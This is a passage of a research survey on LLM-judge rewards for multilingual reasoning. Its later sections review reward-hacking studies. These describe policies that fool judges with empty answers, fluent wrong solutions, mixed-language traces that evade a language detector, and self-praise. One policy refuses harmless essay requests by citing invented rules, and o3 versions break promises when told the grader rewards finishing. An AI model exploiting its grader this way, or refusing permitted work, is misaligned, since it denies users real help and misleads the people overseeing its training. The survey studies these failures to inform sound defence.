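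The reward formula may explain this. Without the judge, switching to English loses one point for language and gains at most one for accuracy, so it cannot raise the total reward. The judge is told that answers may be in various languages and is asked only about their meaning. A clear English solution could therefore win most of its comparisons with weak Telugu ones, and the higher win rate could make switching worthwhile. Sutawika and colleagues did not test this.

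The SP3F paper also reports that SP3F beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own fully trained version of the model, with about an eighth of the training data. This comparison is weaker evidence about the judge, because SP3F was also rewarded for using the required format. The Instruct model scored 2.4% on the Swahili part of Belebele, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The same problem affects the tests on eight languages outside the training set, where SP3F averaged 58.3% on Belebele and the Instruct model 39.9%.

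A simpler option for a user who only wants the right answer is to have the Instruct model translate the question into English before answering it. With this method, the model scored 60.1% on MT Math100, higher than SP3F's 56.8%. In Telugu, it scored 51.5%, compared with SP3F's 35.9%.

### What the English solution adds

To see whether the English solution improves the judge's verdicts, Sutawika and colleagues collected answers from the policy after the imitation stage. They treated a trace as sound if it had led to the right final answer. They then swapped some of the final answers, so that the judge could not always rely on the last line. The table shows how often the judge preferred the sound trace:

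| Final answers in the pair | With the English solution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the sound trace, wrong after the other | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Right in both | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Wrong in both | 59.9% | 46.5% |

The last row matters most for questions that the policy can't yet solve, because the accuracy reward doesn't distinguish between the answers. In that row, the English solution raised the judge's accuracy from slightly below chance to somewhat above it. Since rewards are win rates, the expected difference in reward between the better and worse answer in such a pair is 0.20, compared with 0.72 in the first row.

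The swaps may have distorted these results. A sound trace followed by a wrong answer contradicts itself, and a judge without a reference may penalize the contradiction. That would explain why it did badly in the last row and well in the second, where the unsound trace contradicts its final answer. These figures combine all languages, so they don't show whether an English solution helps more in Swahili than in German.

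Giving the judge the English solution had a small effect on the policy, raising its average score from 63.5% to 64.6%. The score rose on MT Math100 (from 53.6% to 56.8%) and fell on Global MMLU Lite (from 54.7% to 53.7%). Training with no judge gave 44.5% on MT Math100, so about three quarters of the judge's benefit on that test did not depend on the English solution. The same calculation isn't possible for the other tests, because the policy trained with this privileged judge has different scores in the two experiments (72.5% and 75.3% on MGSM, for example).

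GPT-4o-mini also compared the two trained policies' answers without seeing the English solution. It chose the answer from the policy trained with the privileged judge 73% of the time, even though the other policy was trained on verdicts that GPT-4o-mini had made without the solution. This suggests that the policy trained with the privileged judge did more than learn to resemble the English solutions. However, both judges are the same model and probably share many biases, and no people compared the answers.

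### M-Thinker: matching the policy's own English reasoning

Zhang and colleagues used the policy's own English reasoning as the reference. They trained their M-Thinker models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. For each question, the policy wrote eight answers in the target language and eight in English. The researchers kept the question if some but not all of the target-language answers were correct, and used the reasoning from a randomly chosen correct English answer as the reference.

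During training, the judge, DeepSeek-V3, lists the key intermediate results in the English trace, such as equations, calculated values and the final answer. It then looks for the mathematical equivalent of each in the target-language trace. The alignment score is

$$R_{\text{align}} = \frac{\text{number of English results matched in the target-language trace}}{\text{number of key results in the English trace}}$$

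If an English solution to the egg question contained four key results and a Swahili trace matched three of them, the score would be 0.75. The combined reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format or the language is wrong} \\ R_{\text{accuracy}}\,(1 + R_{\text{align}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A wrong answer in the right language gets 0, and a correct one gets between 1 and 2. Because the score from M-Thinker's judge only counts when the final answer is correct, a lenient judge can't reward a wrong answer. But the judge also doesn't help when all eight answers are wrong, which is when SP3F's judge is most useful. M-Thinker's judge may also give a low score to a correct solution that uses a different method, because the intermediate results won't match.

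Zhang and colleagues tested M-Thinker on MMATH, a set of 374 maths problems of varying difficulty, and counted only correct answers that stayed in the language of the question. In the five training languages, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.9% to 61.7%, and the smaller model's from 3.9% to 42.5%. Most of the larger model's gain came from using the right language, since its accuracy regardless of language rose only from 58.6% to 61.8%.

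To measure the judge's contribution, they retrained the smaller model without the judge and with a weaker one. The table shows correct answers in the right language after the first round of training:

| Judge | Five training languages | Five other languages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.4% | 38.4% |
| None | 31.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.7% | 34.1% |

Using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge raised the score in the training languages by 3.7 points, with gains ranging from 0.8 in Korean to 5.2 in Thai. The smaller judge did not improve the score in those languages and made the policy worse in the others, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy scores. When they replaced the policy's own English traces as the reference with traces from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, the score in the training languages fell to 33.7%, possibly because R1's reasoning was harder for the policy to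 reproduce.

Training with the judge also made the small model worse in Arabic, which was not a training language. Without the judge, 73.9% of the model's responses to Arabic questions stayed in Arabic, but with it only 33.3% did. The share of correct answers in Arabic fell from 19.8% to 6.4%. Spanish and Vietnamese, which were also outside the training set, were hardly affected.

All these differences are less certain than they look, because Zhang and colleagues tested the policy at 24 checkpoints late in training and chose the best. This tends to inflate scores, so a gap of three or four points could partly reflect which checkpoints they chose.

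### How strong a language reward has to be

A more common design than M-Thinker's strict penalty is a small bonus for the right language, which the French company Mistral used for its Magistral models. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that pays 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for staying in the target language. Let $a_E$ be the policy's accuracy when it reasons in English and $a_T$ its accuracy in the target language. English then earns more on average if

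$$0.9\,a_E > 0.9\,a_T + 0.1, \quad\text{or}\quad a_E - a_T > 0.11$$

So the bonus should work only if switching to English would raise accuracy by less than about 11 percentage points.

The results roughly fit this calculation. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 11 to 26 points higher on MMATH when it could use English than when the strict penalty kept it in the target language. With the small bonus, it stopped using all five training languages entirely. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was 2 to 13 points, and Korean, which had the largest gap, was the only language it stopped using. It kept to the target language more than 99% of the time in French and Portuguese, which had the smallest gaps, and about 90% of the time in Japanese and Thai. The fit is only approximate because these are test scores, not accuracies during training, and the larger model's target-language scores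 come from runs with the judge.

M-Thinker penalizes a switch to English with a reward of −1, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer in the right language, so no gain in accuracy can make the switch worthwhile. A policy that reasons better in English can therefore benefit from English only when the language detector misses it.

### Mixed-language traces that passed the detector

That appears to have happened when another group, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), reproduced M-Thinker in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. They used its method to train two Qwen3 models, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the same five languages. They report that the trained models often wrote low-quality reasoning full of English and Chinese words.

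The main example is a Thai question about which fractions have decimals that end. The policy gave the correct answer, 202, but its reasoning trace switched between Thai, English and Chinese within single lines, with a few words of Korean and Japanese. The detector, a widely used program called langdetect, classified the whole response as Thai with a probability above 99.9999%.

Wang and colleagues were testing a rival method, Progressive Code-Switching (PCS), which uses no judge. They first translate 30% of the lines in English traces into the target language and train the policy to imitate these mixed-language traces. During reinforcement learning, a program detects the language of each line, ignoring mathematical notation. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, or 1.1 if enough of its lines are in the target language. A wrong answer gets 0.1, and one that is repetitive or badly formatted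 gets 0. At first, only 10% of the lines have to be in the target language. Each time 90% of the correct answers meet the requirement, it rises by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%.

The gradual increase seems to matter. A policy trained instead with a bonus proportional to the share of lines in the target language switched languages quickly but was less accurate than PCS throughout training.

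The table compares PCS with M-Thinker and with a simple language bonus of 0.1. It shows the share of answers that were correct and had at least 90% of their lines in the target language, averaged over the five languages. The figures in parentheses include all correct answers, regardless of language.

| Policy and test | Simple language bonus | M-Thinker | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, MMATH | 20.2% (26.8%) | 23.4% (35.2%) | 32.3% (33.0%) |
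| 4 billion parameters, MMLU-ProX maths | 48.6% (69.0%) | 52.5% (74.9%) | 71.0% (73.9%) |
| 8 billion parameters, MMATH | 30.2% (31.8%) | 34.0% (38.8%) | 37.1% (38.3%) |
| 8 billion parameters, MMLU-ProX maths | 74.2% (77.2%) | 66.1% (78.4%) | 77.1% (79.0%) |

M-Thinker was about as accurate as PCS and more accurate than the simple bonus when correct answers counted regardless of language. But when responses also had to be in the right language, it scored below PCS in every row and below the simple bonus in the last row. The two scores differed most in French, where the smaller M-Thinker model solved 36.5% of the MMATH problems but only 10.1% with a response almost entirely in French.

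The ranking also depends on how much text in other languages is allowed. For the larger model on MMATH, M-Thinker and PCS scored about the same when only 80% of the lines had to be in the target language (38.2% and 37.9%). When the requirement was 95%, M-Thinker fell to 22.9% and PCS to 34.3%.

The simple bonus worked much better here than in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, keeping at least 89% of lines in the target language on average. This may be because the policy had already learned to write mostly in the target language before reinforcement learning began, and because English offered less of an advantage. On MMATH, policies free to use English were only 6 to 8 points more accurate than those with the bonus, a gap below the break-even point.

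### Was the judge or the detector at fault?

The detector wrongly classified a mixture of several languages as pure Thai. A policy could exploit that weakness with or without a judge in its reward. But Wang and colleagues report that the simple bonus largely worked, even though it also relied on a detector that classified whole responses. They blame the combination of detector and judge. They think the policy used English and Chinese, in which it reasons best, to earn the judge's reward, and added enough Thai for the detector to classify the response as Thai.

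This explanation fits the judge's instructions, which are only to match intermediate results. A trace in three languages that contains every result should get full marks under those instructions, so the judge may not have made any mistakes. The developers relied only on the detector to enforce the language requirement.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because M-Thinker also has a much larger language penalty. Failing the language check lowers the reward by 0.1 with the simple bonus and by 1 to 3 with M-Thinker. With the larger penalty, the policy gains more reward by fooling the detector, even without a judge.

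Wang and colleagues did not train M-Thinker without its judge, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues trained both with and without a judge, and in both cases 99.2% of responses in the training languages passed the language check. But they measured this with langdetect, the program used in the reward, so any mixed traces it missed in training it would also have missed in the test. The drop in Arabic is a hint that the judge itself can weaken a policy's use of the target language, though Arabic had no language penalty.

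The comparison may also make M-Thinker look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's. They used different starting models from the original M-Thinker training and did not try responses as long as the 16,000 tokens it allowed. The test also favored PCS, because it counted the language of each line in nearly the same way as PCS's reward.

They checked whether PCS had learned to evade its own detector, for example by packing English into a few long lines. PCS's longest lines were longer than M-Thinker's, but langdetect classified at least 96.7% of PCS's longest lines as the target language, and DeepSeek-V3 found mixed languages in only 0.7% to 1.6%. They ran this check only on PCS and did not report having people read the traces.

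The detector most likely allowed mixed traces, and the judge and the large penalty together created an incentive to produce them. If so, the simplest fix would be to give M-Thinker a detector that checks each line, or to have the judge reject mixed traces. Neither group tested these changes.

### Similarity to an English answer as a reward

PCS avoids using a judge by rewarding only what a program can check, so it gives no direct feedback on whether the reasoning is sound. *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model* (Faisal, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes PB-RLSVR, a method meant to provide that feedback without a judge. The method measures how similar a response is to an English one written by a stronger model.

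It treats the final answer $a$ and the reasoning $z$ separately. For the answer, it uses COMET, a model that predicts how people would rate a translation. For the reasoning, it uses an embedding model $E$, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method compares the reasoning with the English reference twice, first directly and then after a translation model $T$ has put it into English:

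$$R = \Big[\text{COMET}(a, a_{\text{ref}}) + \cos\big(E(z), E(z_{\text{ref}})\big) + \cos\big(E(T(z)), E(z_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big] \times R_{\text{format}}$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The first comparison is there in case the translation is bad, and the second in case the embedding model represents the target language poorly.

Faisal and colleagues trained two models on reasoning questions in eight languages, including Hindi, Polish and Korean. Average accuracy on four multilingual tests was:

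| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 72.8% |
| Imitating translated English responses | 53.0% | 76.0% |
| PPO with a multilingual scoring model | 52.0% | 74.9% |
| PB-RLSVR | 59.6% | 80.2% |

The smaller model also improved in six languages outside the training set, including Swahili and Bengali. It did better when different measures graded the answer and the reasoning than when one measure graded both. It reached only 53.1% with COMET alone and 57.4% with the direct embedding comparison alone.

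These results show that similarity to a good English response can be a useful reward, but they don't show that it works better than a judge. The scoring model in the PPO run was not given the English references, and that run also used a different training algorithm. There was also no run that rewarded only correct final answers, and in SP3F that reward accounted for most of the improvement.

Similarity has its own weaknesses. A solution that ends in 15,000 can look very similar to one that ends in 1,500. The formula also doesn't reward using the target language, and reasoning copied from the English reference would get the highest possible score in both comparisons. The policy therefore has an incentive to switch to English, and the accuracy scores would not reveal the switch.

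### A judge that compares final answers across subjects

SP3F and M-Thinker use a program to check the final answer. Su and colleagues used a reference-based judge instead, on questions from medicine, law, economics and dozens of other fields.

The questions came from Chinese schools and college exams, but GPT-4o-mini translated them into English before training. The experiments therefore don't measure how well the judge follows its instruction to ignore differences in language, and they are mainly evidence about grading in English.

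Two large judges, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer matched the reference, with a kappa above 0.86 for maths and above 0.88 for the other subjects. They could still have made the same mistakes, since their grades weren't compared with human grades.

A policy trained on maths with the 72-billion-parameter judge reached 62.7%, compared with 58.8% for one trained with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge. Su and colleagues then trained the smaller judge on 160,000 of the larger judge's verdicts, and the policy trained with this judge reached 62.5%. The verdicts were on answers that a policy had written during an earlier training run, so the answers included the kinds of errors and untidy formatting found in practice.

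M-Thinker's small judge was no better than having none. That result suggests that training it on DeepSeek-V3's verdicts might have made it useful, with much less compute than DeepSeek-V3 itself needs. But Su and colleagues' judge had an easier task, because it only had to compare last lines with a reference. M-Thinker's judge has to follow a whole trace in Thai or Korean and match its steps with an English one, and a small model may not be good enough at those languages to learn this from another judge's scores.

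Su and colleagues also tested rewards based on the judge's probability of a positive verdict. In maths these did about as well as rewards of 1 or 0, probably because the judge was nearly always certain. Across the other subjects, they raised the policy's score from 27.3% to 31.2% with one training algorithm and from 28.1% to 30.0% with another, but had no effect with a third. Graded rewards like these could help in languages where a judge is often unsure, but only if its confidence falls when it reads a language badly, which the English experiments can't show.

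## Experiments in which a policy learns to exploit its judge

Nearly all the experiments in this section used tasks in English. They test what happens to a judge's errors once a policy has trained on its verdicts for hundreds of steps, which translated answers and human spot checks cannot show.

In the usual design, researchers train a policy on the verdicts of a fixed judge and track a second measure that is not part of the reward. If the judge's scores rise while the second measure stays flat or falls, the policy has learned to exploit the judge. The evidence is strongest in maths, where a program can check the final number. For essays and advice, the second measure is usually a score from another language model, which has its own faults.

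### Answers with no content

The crudest exploit is an answer that contains no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word pieces) and consisted of stock openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them, even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

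The researchers then gave ten answers of this kind, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of judges. None of the ten could be right, so every acceptance was a false positive. The table shows how often five judges accepted some of them on exam questions from many subjects:

| Judge | "Thought process:" | "Solution" | Chinese word for "solution" | Japanese word | Spanish word |
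|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% | 69.6% | 69.7% | 31.0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 69.2% | 68.0% | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 12.0% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The same flaw can exist in several languages but differ greatly in size. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the Chinese word about as often as the English one, but the Japanese word only about a third as often. This test changed only the language of the answer, so it doesn't show how the judges would treat a Japanese non-answer to a Japanese question.

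A larger judge was not necessarily safer, as the two Qwen models show. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict or taking the majority of several verdicts did not reliably help either. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably, perhaps because the judge's only task is then to compare the answer with the reference.

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to reject empty answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled it as a wrong answer. They added these examples to the 160,000 graded answers that Su and colleagues had used to train their judge, and trained two Qwen models on the combined data. The 7-billion-parameter model accepted almost none of the ten empty answers and still agreed closely with human graders on 500 ordinary answers (kappa 0.90). It also rejected the Chinese,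 Japanese and Spanish words, although the published examples of the added sentences are in English.

A judge can reject ten known strings more easily than it can withstand a policy that finds new ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths and consulted a judge only when a program had rejected the answer. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the policy's average score on six tests reached 57.3%, against 55.0% with the program alone. The researchers then trained the judge to grade better. On a fixed set of answers that the program had not accepted, the judge recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

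In reinforcement learning, this improved judge did worse. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward jumped, and its accuracy, as graded by GPT-4o, later fell steeply. The policy was answering with a single bracket or long stretches of gibberish. Its best version, from before the collapse, scored only 55.6%.

A policy trained against a different kind of judge, a 3-billion-parameter model that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first, did not learn to exploit it. The judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that judges that write out their reasoning are easier to exploit because a confident claim in the answer can steer that reasoning.

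The ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted meaningless symbols 24% of the time when the researchers tested it directly, yet the policy trained with it never exploited this weakness.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation: a flaw in the judge matters only if the policy happens to write text that triggers it. They combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure, the number of rewarded answers that a pattern can expect to collect in one training step:

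$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step (256 in their runs), $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. If a policy writes pattern A in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 3.1. If the policy writes pattern B in only 0.3% of its answers but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is 0.7. The policy should learn to exploit A first, although B is the larger flaw in the judge.

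The researchers tested this with 14 kinds of pattern, including empty symbols, false instructions to the grader, and short claims of correctness in a language other than English. Their policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and produced such patterns unprompted only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, so they planted the patterns by replacing about a quarter of the correct solutions in a short round of preliminary training. They recorded each pattern's exposure before reinforcement learning began.

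The policy learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, and was the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. A pattern appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before its use rose sharply, so the policy usually first exploited the pattern whose rewarded answers accumulated fastest.

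Ten further runs tested the exposure measure in harder conditions. In six of them, the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the preliminary data, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six. In the other four, a rule blocked one pattern, and exposure predicted the winner in three. Blocking the pattern that had won a main run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy used another pattern. A developer who bans each exploit after discovering it may therefore gain little time.

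All 12 cases of exploitation occurred in runs on hard questions, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. There were none in the 12 runs on easy questions. This pattern is consistent with the advantage formula.

These results also help explain the puzzle from Huang's study. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies with both 1.5-billion-parameter judges from that study. The specially trained judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the ordinary one on 13%. On hard questions, policies exploited the specially trained judge in all three runs and the ordinary one in one of three. An accuracy test would have favored the judge that was easier to exploit. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, the specially trained judge graded 97.9% of the policy's normal answers correctly, and the ordinary one 93.3%.

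When a policy already writes several kinds of exploit, exposure is good evidence of which flaw it will exploit first. It is weaker evidence of how often exploitation happens without planted patterns. In three control runs without them, the small policy found no exploit within 300 steps. The collapses that Zhao and Huang describe happened without planted patterns, in studies that used larger judges or longer training.

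### Fluent wrong solutions

A program can filter out a lone bracket before it reaches the judge, but a tidy solution containing a mistake is harder to catch. Wang found many such solutions when training policies on GSM8K, a set of English school maths problems, with judges that saw no reference answer. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

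Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in 12 pairings with different judges. The judge accepted more answers by the end in all 11 pairings where Wang logged this, but in none of the 12 did average accuracy on new problems ever rise by more than four percentage points. Half of the pairings are shown here, with values at the start and after 150 steps:

| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
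|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

A flat result could mean that the training recipe was too short or too weak to teach anything. To check, Wang repeated the training with the judge replaced by a program that rewarded only correct answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judge was the reason for its earlier flat result. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance, so its flat scores are weaker evidence about the judge.

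With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on its training answers rose from 23% to 47%, which would have misled a developer watching the run. During training, a policy picks its words partly at random, and at first many of these picks are worse than its most likely words. Training made the policy choose its most likely words more often, which raised its accuracy without teaching it to solve anything new. When Wang had the policy always choose the most likely word, its accuracy was almost the same before and after training.

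Better judges limited the damage. Wang measured how deeply a policy fooled its judge by the rise in the false-positive rate, as a share of the largest rise possible:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the rate went from 26.5% to 86%, so $h$ is 0.595/0.735, or 0.81. Across the 12 pairings, $h$ tended to be lower when the judge had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (a rank correlation of −0.69). Within each model family, the larger judge did better, but judges of similar size differed between families. With the smaller policy and judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, $h$ was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

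Does a good judge resist because it is good, or because it is so much better than the policy? The distinction matters for developers who want to keep using the same judge as their policies improve. Wang defined the gap between the two as

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and $a$ is the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the second term has only two values, −0.71 and 0.45. Apart from that shift, the gap and the judge's quality rise and fall together, so data that fit one explanation nearly fit the other. Separating them would take many policies of different ability, each trained with the same set of judges.

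Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance count against the idea that a judge further ahead of its policy takes longer to fool. In one, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy (2.40) than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy (1.49), but the smaller policy fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. Two comparisons with at most four runs per pairing can't settle the matter, and the statistical uncertainty over all 12 pairings was too large to choose between the explanations. The study also had only one judge smaller than its policy, and that judge could solve about as many problems as the policy.

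Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that much more capable policies can also learn to exploit a weaker judge. At Google DeepMind, they trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, saw no reference answer, and the policy soon overtook it at solving the problems. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. An even weaker judge led to faster exploitation.

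The researchers also trained the policy in a second role, as a critic that argues to the judge that the solution is wrong. The judge's verdicts then stayed accurate for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when a program supplied the rewards. This worked only when each critique was limited to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic also exploited the judge, winning almost every time by writing more.

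### Judges that reason before scoring

Subjective tasks have no final number to check, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores on answers to everyday requests. Some judges reasoned before scoring, and others gave only a score. The researchers then used the judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

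Policies trained with non-reasoning judges came close to the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, both scores rose, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Judging by these scores alone, reasoning judges seemed to stop the policies from exploiting them.

The answers were close to useless. The most successful policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse harmless requests. When the prompt asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, the policy replied that the platform's rules forbade it to write essays. It then added a line that made the answer appear to have ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. The researchers read 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the judge's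 instructions to target the trick, but the trick still worked on gpt-oss-120b.

GPT-4.1 also gave the Llama policy high scores as the judge on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. On the creative-writing part, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% and nearly matched OpenAI's o3 on the benchmark's hard questions (86.2% against 86.8%). This second policy added invented requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer did not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's wishes.

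A judge's agreement with the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, did not predict how well the policies trained with that judge would score. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only the policies trained with the reasoning judge earned high gold scores.

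The explanation may be that the reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues left out this stage, the new judges still agreed fairly well with the gold standard, but policies trained with them received lower scores from it. Imitation may have passed on gpt-oss-120b's errors in judgment, so that both it and the reasoning judges gave undeservedly high scores to the same responses.

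Huang's most robust judge gave verdicts without reasoning, which seems to conflict with these results. However, that judge only had to compare a short maths answer with a reference, while Liu's judges had to assess whole answers without a reference. Neither study supports a general rule about whether a judge should reason.

### Exploiting a rubric

A rubric narrows the judge's task to checking one criterion at a time. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a flaw into such a system to test how policies find it. They added 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain layout. Because they knew the score without the bonus, they could see when a 4-billion-parameter policy began to optimize for the bonus instead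 of quality.

It did so in six of eight runs. The starting point depended largely on whether the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a good answer has the feature, divided by the odds that a bad one has it:

| Feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
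| Particular words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Layout | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

A feature that often accompanies good answers is reinforced along with them, so it spreads before the bonus has had much effect. Self-praise at first appeared mostly in bad answers, which slowed its spread. Once exploitation began, most features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps.

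Self-praise did harm despite its late start. On a test of health questions, training without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The damage did not always show up in Arena-Hard scores. Among the policies trained to follow instructions, the self-praising one scored 10.5 on that benchmark, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus, possibly because the benchmark's judge gives higher scores for the same habits.

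In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Scale AI researchers studied judges' flaws that nobody had planted. They trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The share of these new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. In a typical error, the judge accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

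Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. After training with the stronger judge, the three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including specific content, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The policy had learned to write long answers that covered every point in the rubric and included more false claims.

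### Learning what the grader wants

Besides the specific tricks described so far, a policy might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, a safety organization, and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training.

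They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set the roles are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
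|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests about style, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though more on some tests than others. In a separate open model, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

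Højmark and colleagues do not attribute the change to language-model judges, and rule-based graders could have the same effect. But if a policy can anticipate what a judge will accept, it may not need to find a flaw by chance. Exposure counts only what the starting policy already writes, so in that case it would be a less reliable guide for highly capable policies than for the small one in Lyu's experiments.

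### One judge for training and evaluation

When the same judge supplies the rewards and grades the final test, a policy that has learned to exploit the judge looks as if it has improved. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) runs this risk. It trains models to answer questions in several languages from English documents, and uses one Qwen3 model both for part of the reward and for one of the final measures. The paper acknowledges the danger, reports other measures that don't use the judge, and has a second model regrade the answers. But the second model is also a Qwen3, so the two may share weaknesses. Some of the evidence for SP3F has a similar problem, because GPT-4o-mini was used both to train the policies and to compare their answers.

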